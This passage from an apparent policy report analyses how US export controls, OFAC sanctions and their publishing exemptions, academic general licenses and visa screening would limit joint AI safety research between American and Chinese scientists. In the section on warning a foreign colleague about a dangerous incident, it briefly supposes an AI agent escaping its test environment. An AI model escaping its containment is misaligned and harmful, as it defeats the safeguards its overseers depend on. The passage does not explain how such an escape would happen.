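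Published weights are hard to take back because copies remain wherever people have downloaded them. China's leading developers have relied on publishing theirs, but Beijing may restrict future releases. In October 2026 it proposed adding AI models to its own list of controlled technologies, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

### Which safety work rivals could share

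A piece of safety research's status under the EAR is often separate from how much it would help a rival build stronger AI. Bucknall and colleagues sort research mainly by that kind of risk. They ask whether joint work could advance dangerous abilities in general, help the rival more than one's own side, expose other secrets, or give a hostile partner a chance to do damage. They judge that rivals can more easily work together on research into verification and shared protocols than on shared infrastructure or evaluations, though they do not advise against the latter two.

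The United States has shared safety technology with a rival before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

**Protocols** are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Bucknall and colleagues rate them as low-risk because the participants mostly write down what they all already know. The law is also lenient toward them. Authors who intend to publish a protocol can exchange drafts freely, and the EAR have separate provisions for standards work and for disclosing software vulnerabilities.

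**Verification** means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. The risk looks low because confirming a known fact adds little to anyone's abilities, but the legal exposure can be high. Some of the most promising checks would be built into chips, and designing them may require detailed knowledge of the hardware, which BIS controls tightly. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and rewarding anyone who finds a hidden backdoor. Publishing the designs would also take them outside the EAR.

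Shared infrastructure varies the most in risk. The UK institute's *Inspect*, a set of software tools for testing models, is openly available, so American and Chinese researchers can both use it. A shared computing cluster would be riskier, according to Bucknall and colleagues, and its builders would have to check every Chinese user against the November rule.

Export controls are worst suited to evaluations. Some tests depend on techniques for drawing out a model's full capabilities, and those techniques can also make the model more useful. Telling a model to think step by step, for example, improved performance on many tasks. A researcher can publish such a technique without a license but might need one to send a listed institute the private questions from a harmless test for factual errors.

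| Material | Position under the EAR | Sending it to an Entity List institute | Possible help to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Outside | No license | Usually small, larger for techniques that draw out a model's full abilities |
| Unpublished evaluation methods | Outside if the researchers are free to publish; otherwise probably covered | License if withheld from publication | Usually small, with the same exception |
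| Dangerous test results | As above, but some details may be controlled technology | License likely for withheld details | Small for scores, large for working instructions |
| Access to a closed model | Traditionally not an export if the user gets only answers; Commerce treated it as one in June 2026 | Unsettled; BIS can require a license by letter | Depends on the model and the number of queries |
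| Closed weights | Covered | License | Very large, since the rival gets the whole model |
| Published weights | Outside | No license | Large, but open to everyone |

Dangerous results are easier to share if researchers separate the finding from the details. In July 2026 the UK institute and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They reported that it achieved the most severe kind of break-in on none of 41 test vulnerabilities, while the best closed models averaged about twenty. A foreign colleague can judge the danger from such scores without learning how to carry out an attack. Sharing a transcript in which a model writes working exploit code is legally riskier because, on Rozenshtein's theory, the code itself could be controlled technology. Emailing it to Shanghai would then be an export even if nobody there ever used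 the model.

### Access to the unreleased model

In the running example, the American researcher wants her colleague at the Entity List institute to have access to a model that its developer has not released. On BIS's traditional view, the developer could let him send prompts without a license as long as no answer contained controlled technology. His employer's listing makes this condition stricter, because sending him even EAR99 technology would require a license.

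A careful developer would probably refuse a scientist at a listed Chinese institute anyway. Semafor reported that US officials had objected to Mythos going to partners too closely linked to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company, and the scientist's link is far more direct. The timing is also bad, because under a June 2026 executive order, developers may voluntarily show new models to the US government up to 30 days before release and choose early users together with officials. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not take that route.

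The two could still run his test without giving him access. He could send her the questions, she could run them in the United States, and they could publish the findings together. The results would be outside the EAR unless the developer's confidentiality terms kept her from publishing them. He would have to follow Chinese rules on what he sends and trust her account of what the model did. She would also need to keep her own access; every American customer lost theirs on 12 June.

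Using a model with published weights avoids most of these problems, because each researcher can run a copy in their own country. But they would learn little about the unreleased model from the results, and the Kimi K3 scores suggest that the best closed models are still considerably more dangerous.

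## The exemption for books, papers and other information in US sanctions law

A statute exempts books and papers from the President's emergency sanctions powers, even when a country is under full embargo. The two scientists in the running example would need this exemption if OFAC put the colleague's institute on the SDN List, or if the President embargoed China. They could still exchange finished papers. It is less clear whether they could write one together, and American publishers fought the Treasury over much the same question in 2003 and 2004.

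### What the President may not regulate

Two statutes give the President his main sanctions powers. The embargo on Cuba rests on the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, and the sanctions on Iran and most newer programmes rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). Under IEEPA, the President declares a national emergency over a foreign threat and may then block transactions in which a foreign country or its citizens have an interest. IEEPA has always barred him from regulating letters, phone calls and other personal communication that transfers nothing of value.

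In 1988 Congress passed the Berman Amendment, sponsored by Representative Howard Berman of California. US officials had seized shipments of magazines and books from embargoed countries, and the Treasury had restricted how Americans could pay for informational materials from Cuba, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania recounted in *Marland v. Trump* (2020). The amendment's original wording, reproduced by CustomsMobile, exempted imports and exports of publications, films, photographs, tapes and "other informational materials". The Free Trade in Ideas Act of 1994 added newer media such as CD-ROMs and extended the exemption to information "regardless of format or medium of transmission". According to a congressional report on the 1994 act, quoted in *Marland*, no embargo may restrict, directly or indirectly, the import or export of information that the First Amendment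 protects.

The exemption does not cover exports of information that the government controls under export law for national security, or for foreign-policy reasons connected with weapons proliferation or terrorism. It also excludes information covered by the espionage laws. These exceptions apply only to exports, so they do not stop an American from receiving a paper from Iran.

The export-control exception still refers to the Export Administration Act, which Congress repealed in 2018. TURBOFAC, a research service on sanctions law, suggests that the repeal may have indirectly changed the exemption's scope. The effect on BIS is probably small, because the exemption limits only the President's powers under the sanctions statutes, and BIS now acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An Anthropic customer would therefore have had trouble using the Berman Amendment to challenge the June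 2026 order for blocking the flow of information.

### "Fully created and in existence"

OFAC reads the exemption narrowly. Its regulations protect only works that are "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction, and exclude "substantive or artistic alteration or enhancement" of those works.

This reading depends on the difference between information and services. An embargo usually forbids Americans to provide services to the target country. A finished Iranian manuscript is information, so an American journal may import it. But OFAC regarded editing the manuscript to improve it as a separate, forbidden service to the Iranian author. By the same reasoning, the exemption does not cover commissioning a book from an Iranian, because the publisher is paying for work on something that does not yet exist.

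OFAC had a reason to limit the exemption. If every document were exempt, a consultant could sell engineering advice to an embargoed factory by putting it in a report. But the limit creates a difficulty because publishers, especially scientific journals, rarely print a manuscript exactly as it arrives.

### The dispute over Iranian authors

The dispute began in summer 2001, when a bank flagged a transaction between an Iranian institution and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), according to IEEE Spectrum's *U.S. Treasury Department Issues Free Press Ruling*. IEEE is a professional association that publishes many engineering journals. In January 2002, while still negotiating with OFAC, it cut services to members in Iran, Cuba, Libya and Sudan. They lost their IEEE e-mail accounts and could no longer hold conferences under its name. IEEE Spectrum's *Will U.S. Sanctions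 Have Chilling Effect on Scholarly Publishing* reports that membership in those countries fell from more than 1,700, nearly all in Iran, to about 200.

On 30 September 2003 OFAC told IEEE that editing Iranian manuscripts could be a prohibited service. The American Historical Association (2004) quotes the ruling, which gives reordering sentences and correcting grammar as examples of work that might need a specific license. IEEE could still accept and publish "camera-ready" manuscripts, which could be printed without changes. Violations carried penalties of up to $1 million in fines and up to ten years in prison.

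Berman (2004), who wrote the amendment, called OFAC's position on editing "patently absurd" in *Letter from Rep. Berman to Richard Newcomb, Director of OFAC*. He argued that editing is a normal part of publishing, so the exemption already covers it. He also warned that OFAC's reading threatened a book of poems by Iranian dissidents, whom the United States had no interest in silencing.

OFAC retreated in a second ruling to IEEE on 2 April 2004. It accepted that peer review was exempt, because reviewers only point out problems and the author decides what to change (OFAC, 2004). Copy-editing and translation were exempt too. But OFAC kept the "fully created" test. If an American scholar's work with an author in a sanctioned country led to "co-authorship or the equivalent thereof", the American would be exporting a prohibited service. An American reviewer could therefore tell an Iranian physicist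 that his proof was wrong, but could not fix it with him as a co-author.

Publishers disliked the April ruling as well. The American Historical Association noted that the ruling described IEEE's own procedures, so a journal that worked differently could not be sure it was safe. Peter Givler, director of the Association of American University Presses, objected more broadly that the Berman Amendment and the First Amendment left the Treasury no authority to license publishing at all. Even after the ruling, publishers acted on very different views of the law. The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Publishers will sue U.S. government* (2004) describes a press that held back a book on Cuban archaeology although it had passed peer review. The American Institute of Physics kept accepting manuscripts from every country because it believed it was breaking no law.

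On 27 September 2004 Givler's association sued OFAC, with the scholarly division of the Association of American Publishers, the writers' organisation PEN American Center and Arcade Publishing as co-plaintiffs. Shirin Ebadi, an Iranian human-rights lawyer who had won the Nobel Peace Prize, filed a companion suit in October. According to AUPresses, she could not publish her memoir in Iran, and OFAC's regulations kept Americans from publishing it in the United States.

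OFAC reversed its position in December 2004. It issued a general license that let Americans edit, co-write and market publications with authors in Cuba, Iran and Sudan, and said it wanted dissidents' voices to be heard (The Scientist, *OFAC reverses embargo ruling*). The license took effect on 17 December, more than fourteen months after the first ruling to IEEE. Both lawsuits ended in 2007.

The publishers obtained the permission they needed, but OFAC did not give up its claim to authority over publishing. In AUPresses' *OFAC Plaintiffs Acknowledge Ebadi Settlement, But Continue to Press the Government*, the remaining plaintiffs complained that nothing guaranteed the license would last or would extend to a newly embargoed country. OFAC did issue a similar license for Burma in 2005, but had to add it to the Burmese regulations separately. The April 2004 ruling may not be secure either, since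 TURBOFAC reads 2016 OFAC guidance as a return, in substance, to the narrower view of 2003. If that is right, even an editor who corrects an Iranian author's grammar may again be relying on the license rather than the statute.

### What the publishing license allows

The license for Iran is now section 560.538 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The following table compares the license with the exemption as OFAC read it in April 2004.

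| Act involving an author in Iran | Exemption alone | With the publishing license |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging a finished paper | Allowed | Allowed |
| Reviewing a paper and leaving the changes to the author | Allowed | Allowed |
| Correcting grammar and layout | Allowed | Allowed |
| Substantially rewriting or co-writing a paper | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Paying an advance for an unwritten book | Forbidden | Allowed if normal in the industry |
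| Developing software together | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The license does not apply if the Government of Iran, including its agencies and anyone acting for it, is a party to the transaction. However, *Authorized transactions necessary and ordinarily incident to publishing*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, does not count academic and research institutions or their staff as part of the government. An American can therefore write a paper with a professor at an Iranian state university but not with an official writing on behalf of a ministry. Publishers complained that excluding governments would rule out books such as Fidel Castro's memoirs. The exemption itself makes no exception for governments, so an American could presumably still import an official's finished book.

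The license also does not authorize tailor-made consulting presented as a publication, or work on technology that the export-control regulations specifically cover. The EAR's restrictions on particular recipients, including institutes on the Entity List, still apply.

The ban on software development would hurt AI safety research in particular, because researchers often test models with code, and a paper on a new test may be of little use without it. The license lets Americans add software to a publication only if readers need it to open, search or navigate an electronic text, an allowance OFAC made in 2007. Agreed safety standards would face fewer obstacles, because OFAC treated the license as covering joint works and the development of standards in a later letter to IEEE.

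### The TikTok rulings and the 2024 law

In August 2020 President Trump used IEEPA against TikTok, a video-sharing app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The Commerce Department then ordered American app stores to drop TikTok by 27 September, and American companies that hosted it or carried its traffic to stop by 12 November.

The government said the restrictions applied only to deals between businesses and left users free to exchange whatever they liked. Two federal courts rejected this argument, for different reasons.

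Three people who made a living from TikTok videos brought *Marland v. Trump* in Pennsylvania. On 30 October the court blocked the November restrictions. It pointed out that Congress had forbidden the President to regulate information "indirectly" as well as directly, and that shutting down the app would stop more than 100 million Americans from sharing material on it. The court accepted that a slight effect on information would not violate the statute.

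In TikTok's own case, *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the app-store ban on 27 September, hours before it was due to take effect, and the other restrictions on 7 December. According to ASIL Insights (2021), he found that the government meant to stop data, which it defined as text, images, video and audio, from going to China, and to keep Chinese propaganda out of the United States. Both aims concerned material that the exemption protects.

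These were preliminary orders from trial courts, which had to decide only whether the plaintiffs were likely to win. President Biden revoked Trump's order in 2021, before an appeals court had ruled on it. Still, the reasoning would help scientists, because using IEEPA to forbid American companies to host a Chinese archive of research papers would be much like what Trump tried to do to TikTok.

The exemption also worked quickly in the TikTok cases, where the company sued on 18 September and won its first order nine days later. But TikTok had a fixed deadline and a lot of money at stake. Scientists are more likely to be in the position of the journal editors, who received an unfavorable letter from OFAC and waited more than a year for a remedy.

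Congress later did much of what Trump had attempted by passing a law in April 2024 that barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland* in January 2025. The Berman Amendment was no obstacle, because it limits what the President may do under the sanctions statutes, and Congress had passed a new statute. The First Amendment does bind Congress, but the Court accepted the government's concern about the personal data that TikTok collected from its users. A ban on sending a published article to a scientist would be much harder to defend as a way to protect personal data.

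The law came almost four years after Trump's order, so the exemption would probably survive a short crisis. But researchers could not rely on it through years of hostility if Congress turned against scientific exchange.

### Sending a paper and writing one together

The American researcher may send her colleague the published paper even if OFAC puts his institute on the SDN List. In its April 2004 ruling, OFAC extended its conclusions on peer review and copy-editing to any author "with whom transactions are otherwise prohibited", so she could also review a paper he had finished, and an American journal could publish it.

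The two may also write together now, because the institute is not on the SDN List and the EAR do not cover drafts meant for publication. As soon as the institute was listed, OFAC would probably treat her share of the writing as a service to it. The publishing license for Iran would not cover her, because it is part of the Iranian regulations, so she would need a similar license in the new sanctions programme or a specific license of her own. The same would be true under a general embargo on China, unless OFAC included a publishing license from the start.

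The two researchers could continue at a distance by following the distinction OFAC drew for peer reviewers. Each would write their own papers, comment on the other's finished drafts and leave the other to make the changes. If she published a description of her test method, he could write his own code from it. They would lose time, and nobody could combine their unpublished data, but they could still check each other's results.

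A warning about a dangerous incident might qualify as personal communication, which IEEPA has protected since 1977. A phone call to say that an AI agent had escaped from its test environment would probably transfer nothing of value. If the caller also explained how to repair the failed safeguard, OFAC could argue that this was free technical help. Publishing the repair would avoid this problem under sanctions law, but it would carry the same risk of misuse as under the EAR.

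## Treasury general licenses for academic exchange

The exemption for books and papers does not cover teaching, student exchange or organising a conference, which sanctions law treats as services. Under a full embargo, Americans need OFAC's permission for these, which it has often given through general licenses. The United States does not embargo China, so the two scientists in the running example need no such license today. If that changed, the licenses OFAC wrote for Iran and Cuba would be the best guide to what it might allow.

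### How OFAC issues and ends a license

OFAC sets out its general licenses in the regulations for each sanctions programme, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing* (2016), but it may post the text on its website months before officially publishing it. According to OFAC's *Publication of Iran General License G* (2014), OFAC issued its main academic license for Iran on 19 March 2014 and posted it online the next day, but did not publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, until August.

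*Amendment, modification, or revocation* (1998), section 501.803 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations, lets OFAC revoke general and specific licenses "at any time" unless another law prevents it. The section sets no notice period and does not require a reason. OFAC usually limits the disruption, though. It can issue a wind-down license, which gives people a few weeks to finish or cancel what they were doing, or "grandfather" those who have already paid for a trip.

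Some licenses expire unless they are renewed. OFAC's *General License M-1* (2021) let American universities teach online graduate courses to certain Iranian students from August 2021 until 1 September 2022. Its successor, OFAC's *General License M-2*, ran for one more year. Universities that relied on these licenses depended on a renewal each summer.

### What General License G allowed

Under OFAC's *General License G* (2014), American universities could sign student exchange agreements with Iranian universities and pay scholarships to the students who came. They could process applications and tuition payments from Iran. They could recruit Iranian professors to teach, although those teaching in the United States still needed visas. Testing companies could give university entrance and professional exams to people in Iran.

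The limits depended on subject and level. Iranians could take American undergraduate courses online in the humanities, social sciences, law and business, but in science and engineering they could take only the introductory courses that students of those four fields normally need. American undergraduates could do noncommercial research in any subject at Iranian universities, while graduate students could do so only in the same four fields. An American doctoral student could therefore research contract law at a university in Tehran, but not machine learning.

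The license did not cover sending goods, software or technology to Iran, or providing services to anyone whose assets OFAC had frozen under a different sanctions programme. It also did not give American and Iranian professors general permission to do research together. Professors who wanted to write a joint paper relied on the separate publishing license of 2004.

If the President embargoed China and OFAC copied General License G word for word, the American researcher could accept one of her colleague's students on an exchange, provided the colleague taught at a university. She could not send her colleague the code for her test method. If OFAC had also frozen his institute's assets under another programme, she could not provide any service to it under the license.

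### The suspension of August 2026

General License G lasted twelve years, surviving the sanctions that President Trump reimposed on Iran in 2018 and the American air strikes of June 2025. In the summer of 2026, it briefly seemed that relations might improve. National Law Review's *United States Reverses Course on Iran* (2026) describes a memorandum of 17 June meant to ease sanctions and a license, issued five days later, for trade in Iranian oil. OFAC had revoked the oil license by early July. On 24 August the Treasury announced Operation Economic Outcast, a campaign to sever "every economic lifeline" of the Iranian government.

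That day OFAC indefinitely suspended five general licenses, including General License G. Another covered exchange programmes that American undergraduate institutions ran outside Iran for Iranian students and professors (Steptoe, *Treasury Launches New Broad Iran Sanctions Initiative and Expands Secondary Sanctions Risk*, 2026). A third covered services for conferences in the United States or third countries, and the other two concerned sport and personal remittances. The conference license may be the worst loss for researchers, because a third country is the obvious place to meet when they cannot visit each other.

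OFAC's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2026) attributes the suspension to Iran's attacks on American partners, disruption of energy markets, efforts to rebuild its weapons programmes, attempts to profit from control of the Strait of Hormuz and support for terrorist groups. None of these reasons concerns universities. The suspension took effect on 24 August, two days before the rule appeared in the Federal Register. OFAC skipped public comment because the regulations involve a foreign affairs function.

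OFAC's *General License BB* (2026) gave everyone fifteen days to wind down, until 12:01 a.m. on 8 September. OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026) directed people to apply for a specific license for anything later. The University of California warned its staff in *OFAC Suspends Key Iran-Related Authorizations Affecting Academic Activities* (2026) that such applications take three to twelve months or longer.

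On 10 September, OFAC also adopted a presumption of denial for specific licenses involving Iran, according to its *Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations; Licensing Policy Update under Operation Economic Outcast* (2026). It makes exceptions where the law requires a license and in certain circumstances, such as a risk to life, limb or environmental safety. Help with a dangerous AI system might qualify, but an applicant would have to show officials the danger and then wait for an answer. A refused applicant could normally go to court, because OFAC's decision on an application is final agency action under the Code of Federal Regulations (2025), but that would take even longer.

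The suspension also affected people who had no plans to study in the United States. Times Higher Education's *English language test ban in Iran ‘unfair and counterproductive’* (2026) reports that Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the TOEFL English test, cancelled its exams in Iran. Thousands of Iranian applicants lost access to tests that universities in Britain, Norway and many other countries ask for.

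OFAC's copy of General License G is now stamped "Suspended Indefinitely". *Latest Research System Updates* (2026), a log of OFAC's actions that runs to 20 November, does not list its restoration, though the log identifies the newer Iran licenses only by letter. Because OFAC suspended the license rather than repealing it, OFAC could restore it with a short notice.

### Cuba since 1999

Over the longer history of the Cuba sanctions, presidents have repeatedly allowed and then barred travel for professional meetings and "people-to-people" travel, meaning organised educational trips on which Americans, who need not be students, meet ordinary Cubans. Each time, OFAC amended the Cuban Assets Control Regulations without needing a vote in Congress.

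| In force | What OFAC changed | Notice and transition |
|---|---|---|
| May 1999 | Opened people-to-people trips to organisations with a specific license | None needed |
| March 2003 | Stopped issuing those licenses | Holders could use them until they expired |
| June 2004 | Required most university programmes in Cuba to last at least ten weeks | Two weeks |
| January 2011 | Brought back specific licenses for people-to-people trips and gave accredited universities a general license | None needed |
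| January 2015 | Put group trips under a general license; individuals followed in March 2016 | None needed |
| November 2017 | Ended trips by individuals | President Trump had announced the change in June; earlier bookings stayed valid |
| June 2019 | Ended group trips | In force on publication; some earlier bookings stayed valid |
| September 2020 | Ended attendance at professional meetings | One day |
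| June 2022 | Restored group trips and professional meetings | None needed |
| September 2026 | Ended both again and narrowed the license for universities | One day, with a wind-down for meetings and protection for earlier bookings |

Until 2015, organisations needed a specific license for people-to-people travel, so OFAC could end this travel by refusing to issue more licenses. After that, OFAC had to remove a general license that anyone might be relying on. Even so, OFAC's *Cuban Assets Control Regulations* (2019) removed the license with effect from the day of publication. Three years later, under the Biden administration, OFAC's *Cuban Assets Control Regulations* (2022) reversed the removal and eased some limits on university programmes.

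The latest closure took effect on 30 September 2026, and OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explained it only the day before. People who had booked educational trips to Cuba could still go, but scientists who had booked conferences there could not. Scientists already in Cuba had until 30 October to leave, and the others had until the same date to cancel and claim refunds.

In mid-November, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Educational activities* (2026) still included the general license for accredited American universities. But OFAC's example of what the license now covers is noncommercial research in Cuba that relates specifically to Cuba and counts toward a graduate degree. A joint project on testing AI models would not fit that description.

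### Russia since 2022

OFAC appears never to have issued a Russian counterpart to General License G, largely because academics did not need one. The United States sanctions thousands of Russian people and organisations but has not fully embargoed the country. The University of California's list of the most comprehensive sanctions includes Cuba, Iran, North Korea and the parts of Ukraine under Russian control, but not Russia itself. Treasury sanctions therefore make it harder for an American to work with a physicist in occupied Donetsk than with one at a Moscow university that is not itself under sanctions.

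The exceptions are universities on the SDN List. In August 2022 the State Department added Skoltech, a technology university near Moscow that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had helped to found. Americans may still exchange finished papers with its staff, but they have no general license for teaching or joint research. In April 2022 OFAC did license nonprofit organisations to support education, among other activities, but it did not design that license for research partnerships.

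Sanctions on China would probably begin the same way, with listings of particular institutes. Scientists at unlisted universities would notice little change, but the American researcher's colleague might find his institute listed with no academic license in place. OFAC wrote General License G for a country under embargo, and it has shown less interest in academic licenses when it sanctions institutions individually.

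### Lawful work that firms refuse

A license permits a transaction but does not oblige a bank, software company or university to take part. Firms often over-comply, refusing lawful dealings because the rules are unclear or because they fear the penalties.

Duolingo, an American language-learning company, made its English test unavailable in Iran and to anyone with an Iranian identity document. Iran International's *Iran sanctions reach education* (2026) points out that the ban applies even to an Iranian who travels to Istanbul to take the test. The ban also seems to cover an Iranian citizen who has lived in Oslo for ten years and has no other passport, although US sanctions restrict services to people in Iran or ordinarily resident there. ETS bases its restriction on location and still tests Iranians abroad. However, General License G had expressly covered people who lived in Iran and took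 a test elsewhere, which suggests that OFAC thought those tests needed permission too. ETS may therefore be taking a legal risk by testing Iranian residents abroad, unless some other authorization applies.

Companies outside the United States are also cautious. The British and Australian owners of IELTS, an English test, stopped offering it in Iran on 31 January 2026, and one owner cited "financial and regulatory factors" beyond its control. This was nearly seven months before the suspension of General License G, so the loss of that license cannot explain every service Iranians have lost.

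Universities tend to respond with extra checks. The University of California told staff that an export-control officer must now review every activity involving Iran or people there, including academic collaborations and data transfers. The publishing license still permits some of that work, but a professor who wants to comment on an Iranian colleague's draft may wait for the officer's review or decide it is not worth the trouble.

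Banks gain less from a conference fee of a few hundred dollars than the other parties do, and they risk more. General License G allowed American banks to handle payments for the activities it covered but did not require them to. The Cuba rules have also become stricter. American banks must now reject dollar payments that begin and end abroad if a Cuban has an interest in them, so a Canadian university's dollar payment to a Cuban scientist may never arrive. An executive order of May 2026 also exposes foreign banks to sanctions for "significant" transactions with certain Cuban parties and does not define "significant", according to Legal 500's *OFAC Issues New Cuba Sanctions Program And Amends The CACR* (2026).

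Firms that rely openly on a license can still have their goods seized. When the President issued the May order, OFAC wrote *General License No. 1* (2026) to keep lawful whatever the older Cuban regulations allowed. In October, American agencies seized 90 shipments of biodiesel on their way to a Cuban state importer. The exporters said the fuel was for private buyers whom the older regulations covered. The agencies acted on suspected violations, and the exporters may still turn out to be wrong. Even so, a university lawyer who reads about the case will be less willing to approve a payment to a Cuban state institution.

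### Whether academic licenses go first

Critics of relying on general licenses argue that they are the first thing a government cancels in a crisis. For Iran and Cuba, eight academic permissions make a fair test:

- Three Iranian ones, General License G and the licenses for conferences and third-country programmes, went on the same day in August 2026.
- Two Cuban ones, for group trips and professional meetings, have each ended twice.
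- OFAC wrote the Iranian license for online graduate courses to expire.
- The Iranian publishing license and the Cuban license for accredited universities remain.

OFAC has withdrawn or suspended five of the eight licenses, so the critics are right that such licenses are insecure, but they are wrong about the order in which they end. The Iranian oil license ended about seven weeks before the academic ones, and General License G had survived earlier crises, including open military conflict. In Cuba, the changes followed American elections more closely than events on the island. Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden eased travel restrictions, and Presidents Bush and Trump tightened them.

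Money explains some of the difference. In a fact sheet listed in OFAC's *Cuba Sanctions*, the Trump administration described its 2020 restrictions on Cuba as a way to cut the regime's revenue, and groups of American visitors bring in more money than a few graduate students. But this does not explain the loss of General License G, since tuition and exam fees mostly flowed from Iran to the United States. The Treasury wanted to isolate Iran as a whole, and it restricted small academic exchanges along with everything else. The publishing license probably survived because publishing is so close to what the statutory exemption and the First Amendment protect. OFAC had already faced two lawsuits over it.

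OFAC might suspend a license for AI safety exchange even if the license protected Americans too. Faulty aircraft endanger passengers of every nationality, yet in September 2026, two weeks after suspending the academic licenses, OFAC suspended several aviation permissions for Iran, including its policy of considering licenses for aircraft safety.

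## Visa screening and the exclusion of scientists from rival states

Scientists who have complied with BIS and OFAC rules may still need a visa to meet in person, and no research exemption binds the State Department officials who decide whether to grant one.

### What a consular officer checks

A scientist normally applies for a B-1 visa to attend a conference, an F visa to study, or a J visa for an exchange or research stay. The law presumes that he wants to settle in the United States, and he has to persuade the consular officer otherwise. The officer then considers the grounds for exclusion in section 212(a) of the Immigration and Nationality Act. The State Department's *9 FAM 40.31 Notes*, part of the manual for consular officers, lists among them activity that violates or evades laws against exporting goods, technology or sensitive information. The officer needs only "reasonable ground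 to believe" that the applicant is coming to do this.

Officers use the Technology Alert List, a register of sensitive fields, to identify such cases. According to Testa, Hurwitz & Thibeault's *Possible Visa Delays and Denials for Scientists and Engineers* (2004), the government created the list during the Cold War for visitors from the Soviet Union and other communist countries, and broadened it in 1996. Its aims include stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction and keeping the American lead in "militarily critical technologies", according to the State Department's *9 FAM 40.31 Exhibit I*. If an applicant's work raises concern, the officer asks Washington for a security opinion under the Visas Mantis procedure, which dates from 1998. The check is mandatory for nationals of Iran and other states that Washington designates as sponsors of terrorism if they plan academic work in a critical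 field.

Few consular officers are scientists. An old State Department cable, published by the immigration lawyers' association AILA, told them to listen for key words from the government's list of sensitive technologies when applicants answered questions. Officers also had to refer suspicious cases outside the listed fields, according to Temple University's *Technology Alert List*. The law firm Visaserve's *VISAS MANTIS and Implications for Trump's "Extreme Vetting"* reports that the list and nearly all the current instructions are secret, so applicants cannot check how the rules apply to them. A presentation attributed to the State Department put the average wait at six to eight weeks in 2008, which is long enough to miss a conference.

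Learning something outside the EAR does not break export law, so the fundamental-research exclusion should keep a visit to discuss publishable work from falling under the export ground. But the officer judges what the applicant might do, and does not have to accept the applicant's account. A Chinese scientist who says he tests AI models for hacking ability could easily face a Mantis check, even if he plans to discuss only published papers.

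### Cold War exclusions for belief

In 1952 Congress passed the Immigration and Nationality Act, often called the McCarran–Walter Act, over President Truman's veto. It barred communists and people who advocated communist doctrine from entering the United States, even for short visits, unless the Attorney General granted a waiver.

An earlier version of this bar had already excluded scientists. In 1951 the chemist Michael Polanyi, a well-known critic of communism, could not take up a chair at the University of Chicago because officials objected to his past associations. In 1954 the United States refused a visa to Paul Dirac, a British physicist and Nobel laureate who had travelled to the Soviet Union before the war. He had planned to spend a year in Princeton but went to India instead.

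Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist economist, had visited the United States twice on waivers. In 1969 the government refused him a third, saying that he had departed from his approved itinerary on his previous visit. American professors who had invited him to speak sued, claiming a First Amendment right to hear him in person. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) the Supreme Court agreed that their rights were at stake, and it did not accept the government's argument that his books and tapes were an adequate substitute. But it ruled against the professors, six to three, holding that if the government gives a "facially legitimate and bona fide reason" for an exclusion, courts will not question that reason or weigh it against the interests of the people who wanted to meet the visitor.

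Congress later relaxed the rules that excluded visitors for their beliefs. A 1977 amendment made waivers nearly automatic for people barred only for belonging to a banned organisation. A 1987 law stopped officials from excluding visitors for beliefs or associations that the Constitution would protect in an American, and in 1990 Congress repealed most of the 1952 bar. Officials may still exclude someone whose presence would seriously harm foreign policy, but they may not do so because of lawful opinions unless the Secretary of State personally finds a compelling interest. The State Department's *Table XIX* lists four refusals of temporary visas on foreign policy grounds in fiscal 2022.

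These laws would have helped Dirac and Mandel, but they do little for Chinese engineers today, because consular officers object to their field or university rather than their politics.

### Section 212(f)

Section 212(f) of the 1952 act also lets the President suspend the entry of "any class of aliens" if he finds that their entry would be detrimental to the United States. He can do this without a vote in Congress and for as long as he thinks necessary.

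In 2017 President Trump used section 212(f) to restrict travel from eight countries, most of them with Muslim majorities. Hawaii sued, partly because its state university recruited students and staff from those countries. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) the Supreme Court upheld the restrictions, five to four. It wrote that section 212(f) "exudes deference to the President in every clause". On the claim of religious discrimination, it asked only whether the policy could plausibly serve a legitimate purpose such as security.

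According to the Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations* (2026), courts defer to Congress more on the admission and exclusion of foreign nationals than on any other subject. Congress has given visa decisions to the State Department, which may revoke a visa at any time. A court can review the revocation only if it is the sole ground for deporting someone already in the country.

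Courts sometimes block broad visa and entry restrictions, but a single scientist whom a consulate refuses has almost no chance in court. Proclamation 10948, published in June 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), used section 212(f) to stop new foreign students from entering to attend Harvard. A federal judge in Boston blocked it within weeks. In August 2026 another court struck down a freeze on immigrant visas for 75 countries, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump’s Travel Ban and Visa Pause, by Country*.

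### Proclamation 10043

On 29 May 2020 President Trump used section 212(f) against Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to the military. The White House's *Proclamation 10043* (2020) applies to a Chinese national who meets both of these conditions:

- he seeks an F or J visa to study or do research above undergraduate level;
- he has ever worked, studied or done research at, or now receives money from, an organisation that "implements or supports" China's military-civil fusion strategy, meaning its effort to acquire foreign technology for military use.

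The proclamation exempts work in fields that would not contribute to the strategy, which is the closest thing in visa law to a research exemption. But officials decide which fields qualify, the Secretary of State identifies the people covered "in his or her sole discretion", and the proclamation creates no enforceable rights. It took effect three days after Trump signed it, has no end date, and stayed in force under Biden.

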